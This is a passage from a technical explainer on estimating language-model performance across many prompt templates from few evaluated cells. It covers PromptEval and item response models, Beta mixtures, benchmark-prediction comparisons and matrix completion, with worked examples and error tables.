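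This estimator, pIRT, comes from *tinyBenchmarks*. Maia Polo and colleagues call the version with features X-pIRT. If the true probabilities $p_{ij}$ were known, the formula would give the expected value of $S_i$ given the data, which is the best possible estimate under squared error. PromptEval uses estimated probabilities instead.

Here is an invented template with ten items, of which the evaluator ran four. The fit has set $\theta_i = 0.5$:

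| Item | Difficulty $\beta_j$ | Predicted chance of a 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.89 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | −1.23 | 0.85 | not run |
| 6 | −0.60 | 0.75 | not run |
| 7 | −0.12 | 0.65 | not run |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.55 | not run |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.45 | not run |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.35 | not run |

The four run cells contain three successes, so the plain average is 0.75. The predictions for the other six add up to 3.6, which gives

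$$\hat S_i = \frac{3 + 3.6}{10} = 0.66.$$

In the formula, this is $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.60$. The estimate is lower than the plain average because the items run with this template were easier (average difficulty −0.71) than the items that were not run (0.03).

The predictions for the four items that were run add up to exactly 3, the number of successes. A maximum-likelihood fit of the Rasch model always makes these two totals equal in each row, so replacing the real outcomes with predictions would have left the score at 0.66. If the model includes features or a penalty, the totals can differ, and keeping the real outcomes then corrects the score slightly.

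The correction is small because, under balanced sampling, $\lambda_i$ equals the share of the whole grid that was run. At a budget below 5%, more than 95% of each template's score therefore comes from predictions. In the example with 800 cells and 1,000 requests, 99.2% does.

The evaluator estimates the template distribution by computing $F$ and $Q$ from the estimated scores as if they were the true ones, which gives $\hat F$ and $\hat Q$. PromptEval does not correct the spread of the estimated scores, so they can be too far apart after a Rasch fit without a penalty or too close together after strong shrinkage.

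### What the consistency theorem requires

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, these estimates converge to the true values as the numbers of templates and items both go to infinity. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, the estimated quantile $\hat Q(p)$ converges in probability to the true $Q(p)$, and the W1 error converges in probability to zero. The largest error in any single template's score also goes to zero.

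- The feature vectors of all templates and items must stay below some fixed length. A pool that kept adding templates with ever more line breaks would violate this if the feature were a raw count.
- Every template must have the same number $m$ of cells not run, and $m$ must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of templates. Small budgets satisfy the growth requirement easily, and balanced sampling makes $m$ equal whenever the budget is a multiple of the number of templates.
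- Each outcome must really be an independent draw with probability $\sigma(\psi_0^\top x_i - \gamma_0^\top z_j)$, where $z_j$ holds the features of item $j$, and the fitted weights must converge to the true $\psi_0$ and $\gamma_0$. In other words, the model has to be right and the data have to be enough to learn it.

The proof splits the error in a template's score into error in the predicted probabilities and chance variation in the outcomes. The logistic curve's slope is never above 1/4, so the first part is at most a quarter of the sum of the largest error in any $\theta_i$ and the largest error in any $\beta_j$. Both errors go to zero as the weights converge. The second part remains even with perfect probabilities, because the outcomes in the cells that were not run can add up to more or less than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this moves at least one template's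 score by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2I e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For 100 templates with 992 unseen requests each, the probability of a shift of 7 points or more is at most 1.2%. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, every quantile is within $2\varepsilon$, and the theorem follows.

An evaluator can compute a bound in advance only for the error due to chance. The proof gives no rate or constant for the error in the predicted probabilities, so the theorem gives no confidence interval for a grid of 100 templates and 800 cells. If the item response model is wrong, the theorem's third condition fails and the theorem gives no guidance.

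### Does the Rasch version meet the conditions?

Maia Polo and colleagues cite classical results on logistic regression for the convergence of the weights, but these results apply when the number of features stays fixed as data accumulate. The Rasch version does not meet this condition because every new template or item adds a parameter. The version with 25-dimensional embeddings does not meet it either, because each item still has its own $\beta_j$.

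The proof also measures convergence by the length of the whole error vector, which is calculated from the sum of the squared errors in all the parameters. For the Rasch model this sum does not go to zero. One answer contributes at most 1/4 unit of statistical information, so a template parameter estimated from $n$ answers has a variance of roughly $4/n$ or more. The squared errors of the template parameters therefore add up to about 4 or more on a 100 by 100 grid run in full, and the same is true on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Having more items than templates would make the sum smaller for the templates but larger for the items. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, prove an upper bound on the same sum that grows with the size of the grid, and a separate bound on the largest single error that shrinks as the grid grows.

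The rest of the PromptEval proof requires only that the largest single error go to zero. Chen and colleagues prove this directly for the Rasch model, so their theorem can replace the failing step. The Rasch version is therefore consistent, but under conditions on the number of cells that the PromptEval theorem does not mention.

Chen and colleagues assume that all true parameters stay within fixed bounds, so that no item is practically impossible or certain. They also need every template and item to be linked by a chain of run cells. If half the templates were run only on half the items, and the remaining templates only on the remaining items, an evaluator could add any constant to all the parameters in one group without changing the fit, so the two groups would have no common scale. Linking a grid with $I$ rows and $J$ columns takes at least $I + J - 1$ cells. For 100 templates and 1,000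 items that is 1,099, so 800 cells cannot link the grid.

The number of observed cells also has to grow with the grid. When there are at least as many requests as templates, Chen and colleagues require the number of cells run per request to grow faster than both the logarithm of the number of requests and the square root of the number of templates. These growth rates set no exact threshold, but for scale, the square root of 100 is 10, and running ten cells per request with 100 templates covers 10% of the grid, twice the largest budget considered in PromptEval.

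Peng and colleagues proved that a much weaker requirement is enough for grids whose two sides have similar lengths. If an evaluator runs each cell independently with probability $p$, then $p$ only needs to be at least a constant times $\log r / r$, where $r$ is the length of the shorter side. For a 100 by 100 grid, $\log r/r$ is 4.6%, and the required minimum is this figure times a "sufficiently large" constant. When $p$ is below $\log r/r$, independent sampling almost surely leaves parts of a large grid unlinked. Balanced sampling is less prone to this because it leaves no row or column empty unless it runs out of cells to assign, but neither theorem was proved for it. In simulations on grids of 1,000 by 1,000 and 1,000 by 1,500 with $p = 10\log t/t$, where $t$ is the number of items, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two parameters 93.3% to 95.8% of the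 time. On the square grid, this value of $p$ gives about 69 answers per respondent, far more than eight.

If the number of templates stays fixed, the maximum-likelihood estimates of the Rasch model stay wrong however many items are added, even with no missing cells, because each new item brings a new parameter and only a limited number of answers. The same problem arises when templates are added and the number of items stays fixed. Chen and colleagues mention that, for the simple Rasch model, one can avoid this by treating the parameters of the longer side as draws from a distribution and estimating only that distribution, as the Beta fit does with template scores. They add that extending this approach to more general models with missing cells is not straightforward.

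The theory of Chen and colleagues gives approximate confidence intervals for a template's parameter, which the PromptEval theorem does not. It again applies to large grids, under somewhat stronger conditions. The variance of the estimate is one divided by the sum of $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ over the template's run cells. For a template with eight run cells and a refusal probability of 0.90 on each, that sum is 0.72 and the standard error is 1.18 log-odds. The 95% interval for the refusal probability on a request of that difficulty is 47% to 99%, even if all item difficulties are known exactly. Chen and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with half of the cells run, at least 100 per respondent, and coverage was close to 95%.

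### When the model is wrong

A wrong model causes different errors with features than without them. Suppose two templates have the same features but true refusal rates of 85% and 95%. The fit gives both the same $\theta_i$ and a predicted rate of about 90%, and running more cells from other templates will not separate them. Each template's own cells affect its estimate only through $\lambda_i$, so with 5% of the grid run, the estimate for the template at 85% is about 89.75%.

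The Rasch version is more forgiving because of the way it balances rows. If cells are chosen evenly at random and every row and column has enough of them, the fitted probabilities for a template add up to its true total over all items, even if the pattern across individual items is quite wrong. So a template that does well on one kind of request and badly on another can still get the right score. This has limited practical value because it requires many cells per template, and with that many the plain average is accurate too.

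*tinyBenchmarks* offers a compromise for the case it was built for, in which a model's ability is the only new parameter and the item parameters come from other models. The plain average of a random sample is unbiased but noisy. The IRT estimate is steadier, but if the model is wrong it has a bias that more data will not remove. The paper therefore combines the two, giving the plain average the weight

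$$w = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + s^2/n},$$

where $b$ is the likely bias of the IRT estimate, $s^2$ is the variance of a single outcome and $n$ is the number of answers. With a bias of 5 points and an outcome variance of 0.09, the plain average gets 18% of the weight at $n = 8$ and 58% at $n = 50$. To estimate $b$, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues fit the IRT model on some of the fully tested language models, predict the scores of the others from half of their answers, and take the average gap. PromptEval has no such step, and an evaluator who wanted to add one would need a few templates run on every item, or the full grid of a similar language model.

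Another approach keeps the statistical model out of the final estimate. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) notes that the uncertainty guarantees of earlier model-based methods hold only if their model of the outcomes is correct. Its method uses such a model to choose which questions to ask a language model next, then builds a confidence interval that remains valid in large samples even if the model was wrong. The interval is for one language model's accuracy on a set of questions, which corresponds to a single row of the grid, not the distribution over a hundred rows.

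## How accurate are the estimates on accuracy benchmarks?

Researchers test these methods on complete grids by hiding all but a few hundred cells, estimating the template scores from the remaining cells, and comparing the estimates with the true scores. Maia Polo and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind for PromptEval in 2024, and the main comparison since then reuses their grids.

### PromptEval against plain averages

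Maia Polo and colleagues used three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They ran 15 open models on it, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, under 100 templates that differ in separators, spacing and other formatting details. For the other two benchmarks, they reused the paraphrased instructions and outcomes of Mizrahi and colleagues. BIG-bench Hard is a set of tasks on which earlier models scored below the average human, and the data cover 11 models, 15 tasks of 100 items each and 136 to 188 templates per task. LMentry is a set of simple language exercises, and the data cover 16 models, 10 tasks of 26 to 100 items and 226 to 259 templates. Each model on each subject or task gives one grid. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, so the experiments are better evidence about the estimators than about how much templates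 matter today.

The budgets were 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 cells per grid. On average, 200 cells is 0.88% of an MMLU grid and 1.15% of a BIG-bench Hard grid. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random draws and gave every method the same balanced sample of cells.

The only baseline was the plain average of each template's own cells, which is weak at these budgets. With 200 cells and 100 templates, each template gets two cells, so its average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If every template had a true accuracy of 70%, these averages would have a W1 error of about 29 points. With 1,600 cells, the error would still be about 9 points.

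All versions of PromptEval, including the plain Rasch version, generally did much better than this, and the versions with template features did best. Features from a pretrained text encoder worked on all three benchmarks, while counts of line breaks, colons and the like did poorly on LMentry. The encoder trained on other models' complete grids helped a little more, mainly for extreme quantiles and small budgets on MMLU.

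The median could usually be estimated from 200 cells, but the 5th and 95th percentiles usually needed more. This would be expected if the main error is in the spread of the estimated scores, because a spread that is too wide or too narrow makes both ends wrong but leaves the middle roughly right. The median also lies close to the overall mean, which any random sample estimates well.

Errors were larger for MMLU subjects with many items. The largest subject has 1,534 items, so even a budget of 1,600 cells gives almost every item only one cell, and one cell per item provides almost no information about the templates. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend larger budgets for such subjects.

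They also repeated the main experiment with a random fifth of the templates, which leaves 20 on MMLU. PromptEval still beat the plain averages, but by less. With the same budget, each remaining template has five times as many evaluated cells, so its average is less noisy, and there are fewer other templates whose results can improve the estimate. The method is therefore most useful for large pools of templates.

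Maia Polo and colleagues also varied the prompts given to a judge instead of those given to the models under test. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a language model compares each reply with a reference reply. They wrote 100 prompts for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had it score four models of similar strength. With about 2% of the 80,500 pairs of instruction and judge prompt, PromptEval again estimated the distribution of scores far better than plain averages. Some judge prompts raised the scores of all four models and others lowered them, but the ranking of the models still changed under 36% of the prompts. When models are close, an evaluator who tries a single judge prompt therefore has a sizable chance of getting a different order from the usual one.

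In the second experiment, the evaluator searched for the best template by spending the budget in rounds and dropping the templates that looked worst after each one. Maia Polo and colleagues measured regret, the accuracy of the truly best template minus that of the chosen one. Regret was lower with PromptEval's estimates than with those of TRIPLE, an earlier method that used the same template features. This is their only direct evidence that PromptEval can tell templates apart, because W1 and quantile errors compare sorted lists of accuracies without matching each accuracy to its template.

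### The Beta mixture on the same grids

Maia Polo and colleagues plotted their errors as curves. Exact figures for the same three benchmarks come from Tironi and colleagues, who compared their Beta mixture with pIRT (the Rasch version of PromptEval) and X-pIRT (the version with features) in November 2026. They ran no language models and used the complete grids from 2024: 855 for MMLU, 165 for BIG-bench Hard and 160 for LMentry. The three methods saw the same cells, drawn with PromptEval's balanced sampling and three random seeds. These are the mean W1 errors in percentage points:

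| Benchmark | Method | 300 cells | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | pIRT | 8.53 | 5.31 | 4.30 | 3.66 | 3.11 |
| | X-pIRT | 5.90 | 2.99 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| | Beta mixture | 3.68 | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.49 |
| BIG-bench Hard | pIRT | 8.67 | 7.78 | 6.73 | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| | X-pIRT | 3.70 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| | Beta mixture | 5.25 | 3.80 | 3.28 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
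| LMentry | pIRT | 8.91 | 7.44 | 6.82 | 5.75 | 4.84 |
| | X-pIRT | 5.51 | 5.14 | 5.12 | 5.09 | 5.08 |
| | Beta mixture | 6.58 | 4.48 | 3.88 | 3.62 | 3.20 |

The Beta mixture had lower error than pIRT in all 15 settings, by 46% on average. At 300 cells, it had the lower error on 93% of individual MMLU grids, 88% of BIG-bench Hard grids and 81% of LMentry grids.

The mixture is probably more accurate than pIRT because it has fewer parameters. At 300 cells, an MMLU template has three outcomes, and pIRT still fits a separate parameter to it, so the resulting scores are mostly noise. With a single Beta component, the mixture has only two parameters for the whole pool, and it allows for the noise. Tironi and colleagues found the largest gains at the 5th and 95th percentiles, where errors in the spread matter most. The exception is the 5th percentile on LMentry, where pIRT was more accurate at every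 budget. A few templates there may do far worse than the rest, and a smooth Beta curve may not extend far enough to include them, but Tironi and colleagues do not investigate this.

The mixture needs more than one cell per template, because one outcome per template identifies only the overall mean. With a budget of 300 cells, each template has three cells on MMLU, about two on BIG-bench Hard, and between one and two on LMentry. The mixture's error rises as the cells per template fall, from 3.68 points on MMLU to 5.25 on BIG-bench Hard and 6.58 on LMentry.

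X-pIRT had the lowest error of the three methods in nine settings: all five on BIG-bench Hard, the three largest budgets on MMLU, and the smallest budget on LMentry. Unlike the mixture, it uses information about which item produced which outcome and what the template looks like. It needs several cells per item to use the item information. A budget of 300 cells provides three per item on BIG-bench Hard, where a grid has 100 items, but only about one per item on MMLU, where an average subject has about 250. X-pIRT overtakes the mixture on MMLU at 900 cells, which provide between three and four per item.

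On LMentry, the feature-based method's error falls only from 5.51 to 5.08 points between 300 and 1,500 cells, and by then even pIRT does better. An error that shrinks so little with more data suggests bias, most likely from the assumption that a template's features determine its score. The MMLU templates suit that assumption because Maia Polo and colleagues generated them by varying a few features of format. LMentry's templates are paraphrases, which an encoder may place close together even when the model responds to them differently. But BIG-bench Hard's templates are also paraphrases, and features work well there. An evaluator with a new set of templates therefore can't tell from the text alone whether features will help.

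### Is a random sample good enough?

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues predicted template scores in a different way. They used results from eight LLaMA models on 750 items from ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, under 15 instruction templates. They fitted an item response model to the full results of some model-template pairs, then predicted the scores of the other pairs from a few items each. They tested random splits, a split that held out the largest models, and splits that held out half of the templates, and reported that the approach looked promising in all of them. Fifteen templates are too few to learn much about the tails of a distribution. The method also requires results on every item from other templates or other models.

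Methods that rely on complete rows have drawn a serious objection. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's benchmark score from at most 50 items, given the complete results of other models. They used 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one setup the new models were a random quarter of all the models. In the other, the complete rows came from the weaker half of the models and the new models were the strongest 30%, as happens when a developer tests a model better than its predecessors. The table gives the average error in percentage points with 50 items:

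| Method | New models like the old ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression from the sampled items to the full score | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| pIRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| pIRT blended with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models resembled the old ones, almost every method beat the random-sample mean. When the new models were stronger, only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) did, on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW predicts the new model's result on every item from the other models' results, averages the predictions, and corrects that average by the mean prediction error on the items that were run. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is close to the sample mean.

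Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling with twice as many items is more accurate than every other method. Their averages support this for stronger models, where the mean of 100 random items is off by 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 items is off by 4.0. For similar models, however, regression on 50 items is off by 2.9 points, less than the 3.3 points for the mean of 100 random items.

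Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) replied in *BayesAME*. Their method groups items that had the same pattern of results across the earlier models, and assumes that a new model will do about equally well on groups with similar patterns. It updates its estimates after each answer and stops when they are precise enough. When the groups are small, it chooses the next item to reduce the uncertainty most, and otherwise it draws items at random.

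Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested it on seven benchmarks, both with new models that resembled the old ones and with stronger ones. It beat the random-sample mean in all 24 comparisons. Its error was 10% to 37% lower on right-or-wrong scores and 29% to 63% lower on continuous scores, which in most cases were the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The error measure adds up errors over all sample sizes and gives more weight to the larger sizes, so these percentages can't be converted into points of error at any one sample size.

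The two papers disagree less than their framing suggests. A Bayesian version of AIPW with randomly chosen items also beat the random-sample mean in all 24 comparisons, often by nearly as much as BayesAME. In seven of the 12 comparisons with right-or-wrong scores, BayesAME chose its items at random, so its whole gain came from how it computed the estimate. The results for item response theory (IRT) differ more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, IRT beat the random-sample mean for similar models and did slightly worse for stronger ones. In Cordero Encinar and colleagues' 12 comparisons with right-or-wrong scores, it did worse than that mean in 11, including all six with stronger models. They note that IRT needs hundreds or thousands of earlier models to estimate item parameters reliably.

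Most of this applies only to predicting new models. PromptEval and the Beta mixture start without any complete rows, so they don't rely on new models resembling old ones. The problem Zhang and colleagues found does apply to the template test in *tinyBenchmarks* and to PromptEval's specially trained encoder, which learned its features from other models. Maia Polo and colleagues trained that encoder on a random half of the models and tested it on the rest, which is easier than testing it on models that differ systematically from the training set.

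The error of the random-sample mean does carry over to templates, because a template's row is sampled in the same way as a model's. With fifty random items, the error on one row is nearly 5 points. Sampling fifty cells for each of 100 templates would take 5,000 cells, about a fifth of an average MMLU grid. AIPW would not make estimates from two or eight cells per template accurate either, because its correction is itself an average over those few cells.

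### How much spread is there to find?

The random-sample objection has a counterpart for templates, which is that these methods may not beat simply reporting the average of all the sampled cells for every template. Neither Maia Polo and colleagues nor Tironi and colleagues include this estimate in their comparisons. Its accuracy depends on how much the templates' true accuracies differ.

The templates differ little in accuracy on MMLU as a whole, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best of the 15 models under every template. Within individual subjects, the gap between the best and worst of the 100 templates averaged around 10 points for most models. These gaps mostly cancel in the total because a template that does well in one subject often does badly in another. Maia Polo and colleagues measured how consistent the template rankings were with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement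 and 1 when they are identical. For a given model, W across subjects ranged from 0.06 for Flan-T5-XXL to 0.45 for Gemma-7B-it. Across models within one subject, it never went much above 0.25.

A gap of 10 points between the best and worst of 100 templates corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2 points if the scores are roughly normal. That is enough for a rough calculation of how the single number would do. At an accuracy of 70%, the average of 300 random cells has a standard error of 2.6 points. Reporting it for all 100 templates would give an expected W1 error of about 2.6 points, because the true scores are also spread around their own mean. Set against the errors that Tironi and colleagues measured on MMLU, this gives:

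| Cells | Same number for every template (calculated) | Beta mixture | X-pIRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.6 | 3.68 | 5.90 |
| 600 | 2.2 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| 900 | 2.0 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| 1,500 | 1.9 | 1.49 | 1.05 |

By this estimate, the methods start to give more accurate template scores on MMLU than a single average used for every template at around 900 cells, or just under 4% of an average grid. The calculation is crude because it applies one typical gap to all models and subjects. For a model with much larger gaps, the more elaborate methods would overtake the single average with fewer cells. Balanced sampling, on the other hand, would make the single average somewhat more accurate than purely random sampling does. The single average also can't show the tails of the score distribution, which are often the reason for running many templates.

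The threshold may be higher for current models. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, even the worst paraphrases barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. When templates differ this little, the sampling error in the overall mean is larger than the variation between templates, even with 1,500 cells.

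## When can matrix completion borrow from other models or tasks?

An evaluator with 800 answers from one language model can often find more data, because someone has already run the same items on other models or the same templates on other tasks. Matrix completion, a family of methods for filling gaps in a table, can use these data. It is best known from recommender systems, which predict how a person would rate thousands of films from the few they have rated.

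### Filling in a low-rank table

The methods work when the table has low rank. In a table of rank $r$, every row is a weighted sum of $r$ patterns, so in a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of one pattern. Suppose the pattern in a rank-1 table with four columns is (2, 4, 6, 8). If the only known entry in a new row is a 6 in the second column, the row must be 1.5 times the pattern, so the other three entries are 3, 9 and 12. A table of rank $r$ needs at least $r$ known entries in every row and every column.

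A table with $I$ rows, $J$ columns and rank $r$ has only $r(I+J-r)$ free numbers. A 100 by 100 table of rank 3 has 10,000 entries but only 591 free numbers, so a small share of the entries can determine the rest. This fails for some low-rank tables, such as one that is zero everywhere except in one cell. That table has rank 1, but the other cells don't determine the value of the nonzero one. The theory therefore assumes that no single row or column dominates a pattern, a condition called incoherence. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) also makes this assumption.

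The evaluator does not know the patterns in advance, so the fit has to estimate them along with each row's weights. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compared several methods for this on a table of benchmark scores. Soft-Impute fills the gaps with guesses, finds the closest table of low rank, copies that table's values into the gaps, and repeats until the values settle. Alternating least squares holds the column patterns fixed and finds each row's weights by a penalized regression on that row's known entries, then holds the weights fixed and updates the patterns. Nuclear-norm minimization minimizes the squared error on the known entries plus a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths (singular values) of all the patterns in the table. The penalty shrinks weak patterns to zero, so the rank doesn't have to be set in advance. The problem is also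 convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

These methods expect measurements with moderate error, but a template grid contains only 0s and 1s. Even if the underlying probabilities follow a few patterns, the outcomes don't, because each one is a separate random draw. One-bit matrix completion therefore assumes that the table of log-odds $M$ has low rank, with

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma(M_{ij}),$$

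and looks for the low-rank $M$ that makes the observed outcomes most likely. Li and colleagues fit a model of this kind by alternation. With the item patterns fixed, each row's weights come from a logistic regression on that row's outcomes, and then the roles switch. After each round they cut the table back to rank $r$ and clip its entries to a fixed interval. The clipping prevents the infinite estimates that an unpenalized Rasch fit can give.

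### Item response models are low-rank tables

The Rasch model is a special case in which the table of log-odds has rank at most 2. Its log-odds are $\theta_i - \beta_j$, so each template's row is a weighted sum of two patterns across the items. One is a constant, with weight $\theta_i$, and the other is the negative difficulties $-\beta_j$, with weight 1. A general table of rank 2 has about twice as many free numbers, because the Rasch model fixes the first pattern and gives every template the same weight on the second.

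Multidimensional item response theory is the general version. Each template has $K$ parameters instead of one, and each item has $K$ discriminations, which set how strongly it responds to each of them:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} - \beta_j.$$

This table has rank $K+1$ at most. With $K=1$ it is the 2PL model. A model with $K \ge 2$ can represent a template that raises refusals on requests about weapons and lowers them on requests about medicine, which the Rasch model cannot. The cost is more parameters:

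| Model of the log-odds | Parameters, 100 × 100 grid | Cells per parameter with 800 cells | Parameters, 100 templates × 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 199 | 4.0 | 1,099 |
| 2PL | 298 | 2.7 | 2,098 |
| Any table of rank 2 | 396 | 2.0 | 2,196 |
| Any table of rank 3 | 591 | 1.4 | 3,291 |

The last row of the table is too optimistic when outcomes are lopsided, because each cell contains only $p(1-p)$ units of information, which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. If the language model refuses 90% of the requests, 800 cells contain about as much information as 288 cells at 50%, which is fewer than half the number of parameters in a rank-3 table. With a budget below 5%, an evaluator therefore can't learn much beyond the Rasch model from a single grid of this size, and needs other data to learn more.

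### Adding a third dimension

With results from several language models, the grid becomes a three-way table, or tensor, of templates, items and models. Li and colleagues assume that this table has a Tucker structure, in which each dimension has a few patterns and a small core array sets how they combine. With 100 templates, 100 items, 15 models and three patterns per dimension, this structure has 645 free parameters, compared with 8,865 for fitting a separate rank-3 matrix to each model. Evaluating 800 cells per model gives 12,000 cells in total, or about 19 per free parameter.

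That saving requires all the models to share the same patterns of response to templates. If they share only item difficulties, a Rasch model has 100 difficulties and 1,500 template parameters, one for each template on each model. Each difficulty is estimated from 120 cells, which is plenty, but each template parameter is still estimated from only eight.

Knowing the difficulties helps, and the variance split that Romanou and colleagues measured gives a rough limit on how much. For most open-weight models, items accounted for about half of the variance, so knowing the difficulties perfectly would help about as much as doubling the number of cells. For the commercial models, the items' share was below three quarters, so it would help less than quadrupling the number of cells. These shares come from accuracy results. If they also held in the refusal example, with eight cells per template and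 a true spread of 3 points, the remaining noise variance would still be about three times the variance of the real differences, so borrowed difficulties alone would not make the scores of individual templates accurate.

### How much structure do models and tasks share?

Tables of models by benchmarks have a simple structure. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. When they hid some of the scores and predicted them with tables of different ranks, rank 2 gave the smallest error. In the largest parts of the table without gaps, two components explained 91% to 98% of the variance. These parts are small, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13, so none could have had more than seven components, and the hidden-score test is better evidence. The main component tracks general capability. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks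 from competition mathematics and web search.

With half of each model's known scores hidden, the best method that could predict every missing score had a median error of 4.6 points. It converts percentage scores to log-odds, then models them as a rank-2 term, fitted by alternating least squares, plus an offset for each model and each benchmark. An error of 4.6 points is small enough to place a new model roughly, but it is more than twice the standard deviation across 100 templates on a typical MMLU subject, which is about 2 points. Each score in the table also comes from whatever prompt the developer or leaderboard used, so template effects enter as noise.

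Li and colleagues tested low-rank fits on votes from Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two anonymous models. The data were 81,150 votes on 30 models in 10 categories such as mathematics and creative writing. The probability that one model beats another in a category depends on the difference between their latent scores in that category. Separate fits for each category have 290 free numbers and a rank-3 fit has 108. On the full data, three components explained about 95% of the squared entries of the score table, so they used rank 3 and then kept only a fraction of the votes:

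| Share of votes kept | Votes | Spread of estimates from separate fits, relative to the low-rank method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,230 | 1.24 times |
| 10% | 8,115 | 1.47 times |
| 5% | 4,058 | 1.50 times |
| 2% | 1,623 | 5.50 times |

Borrowing across categories helped most when data were scarcest. It also introduced some bias, because the true table isn't exactly of rank 3. At 2% of the votes, the low-rank method's 95% intervals contained the full-data value 91.5% of the time. The theory covers tables with three or more dimensions, but this test used only two, and neither was templates.

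### Imputing a whole template distribution

The experiment closest to the subject of template distributions reuses the PromptEval data on MMLU. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025), in *N2-Bench*, built a table of 15 models by 57 tasks in which each entry is the whole distribution over 100 templates. They kept each entry with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, and filled in the others with nearest-neighbor methods. These don't estimate patterns. To fill in the entry for one model on one task, the program

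1. measures how far the model's distributions are from those of every other model, averaged over the tasks that both have;
2. keeps the models within a certain distance, which cross-validation sets;
3. combines those models' distributions on the target task.

The same procedure can compare tasks instead of models. The estimate depends on how the neighbors' distributions are combined. Suppose two neighbors have template scores centered at 66% and 74%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. Chin and colleagues tested two methods. KernelNN pools the neighbors' distributions, which here would give two peaks and a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. W2NN, which is based on the Wasserstein distance, averages the quantiles, which would give a single peak at 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator measuring a model's sensitivity to wording would prefer the W2NN estimate,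 because the gap between the neighbors' average scores is not an effect of wording.

The error fell as the share of known entries rose. Chin and colleagues measured it by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the true and imputed cumulative distributions, so the results are hard to compare with W1 errors. Each known entry requires a complete grid, about 25,000 model calls for an average subject. Keeping 30% of the entries takes about 6.3 million calls, whereas running 1,500 cells in each of the 855 grids takes about 1.3 million. The method makes sense when complete grids already exist for some models and the evaluator wants a first guess for a model and task that nobody has run together. It estimates the distribution's shape and position, but not which template is best or worst.

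### Gaps that are not random

Standard guarantees for matrix completion assume that the known entries are a random sample of the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that theirs are not. Only 23.3% of the table has a score, popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and developers report newer models on different benchmarks from older ones. If developers tend to publish results that make their models look good, a fit to those results will overestimate the missing scores. The hidden-score test can't detect this, because every hidden score was also published.

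A stricter test trained the method only on models released before the one it had to predict. Across 27 models, the median error was 9.2 points with one score from the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the scores the method was given count as predictions with zero error. Predictions were worse for models without a close match in the table, for benchmarks with few scores, and when the training data contained only old models. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that methods relying on other models' results do badly when the new model is stronger than the old ones.

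Li and colleagues tried to correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to the kinds of comparison that users rarely make, which requires every kind to have some chance of appearing. On the Arena votes, where the largest category had about seven times as many votes as the smallest, the weighted low-rank method was less precise than separate fits. Its estimates of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score had a standard deviation of 0.355, compared with 0.199 for separate fits and 0.151 for the low-rank method without the weights. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, instead trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables with many kinds of gaps, including gaps whose presence depends on the missing value. On tables of language model scores, the network beat kernel ridge regression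 on two collections and lost to it on two others, including MMLU.

In a template grid, the evaluator chooses which cells to run. If that choice is random or balanced, the missing cells don't cause selection bias, and only results borrowed from outside the grid can introduce it. Safety tests can still have unplanned gaps when a provider blocks a request before it reaches the model or returns nothing.

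### Predicting jailbreak susceptibility from a few probes

In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, a column named "Safety" was among the five benchmarks with the weakest connection to the general capability component. Capability scores may therefore be relatively poor predictors of safety, and other models' results on the same safety test are a more natural source to borrow from.

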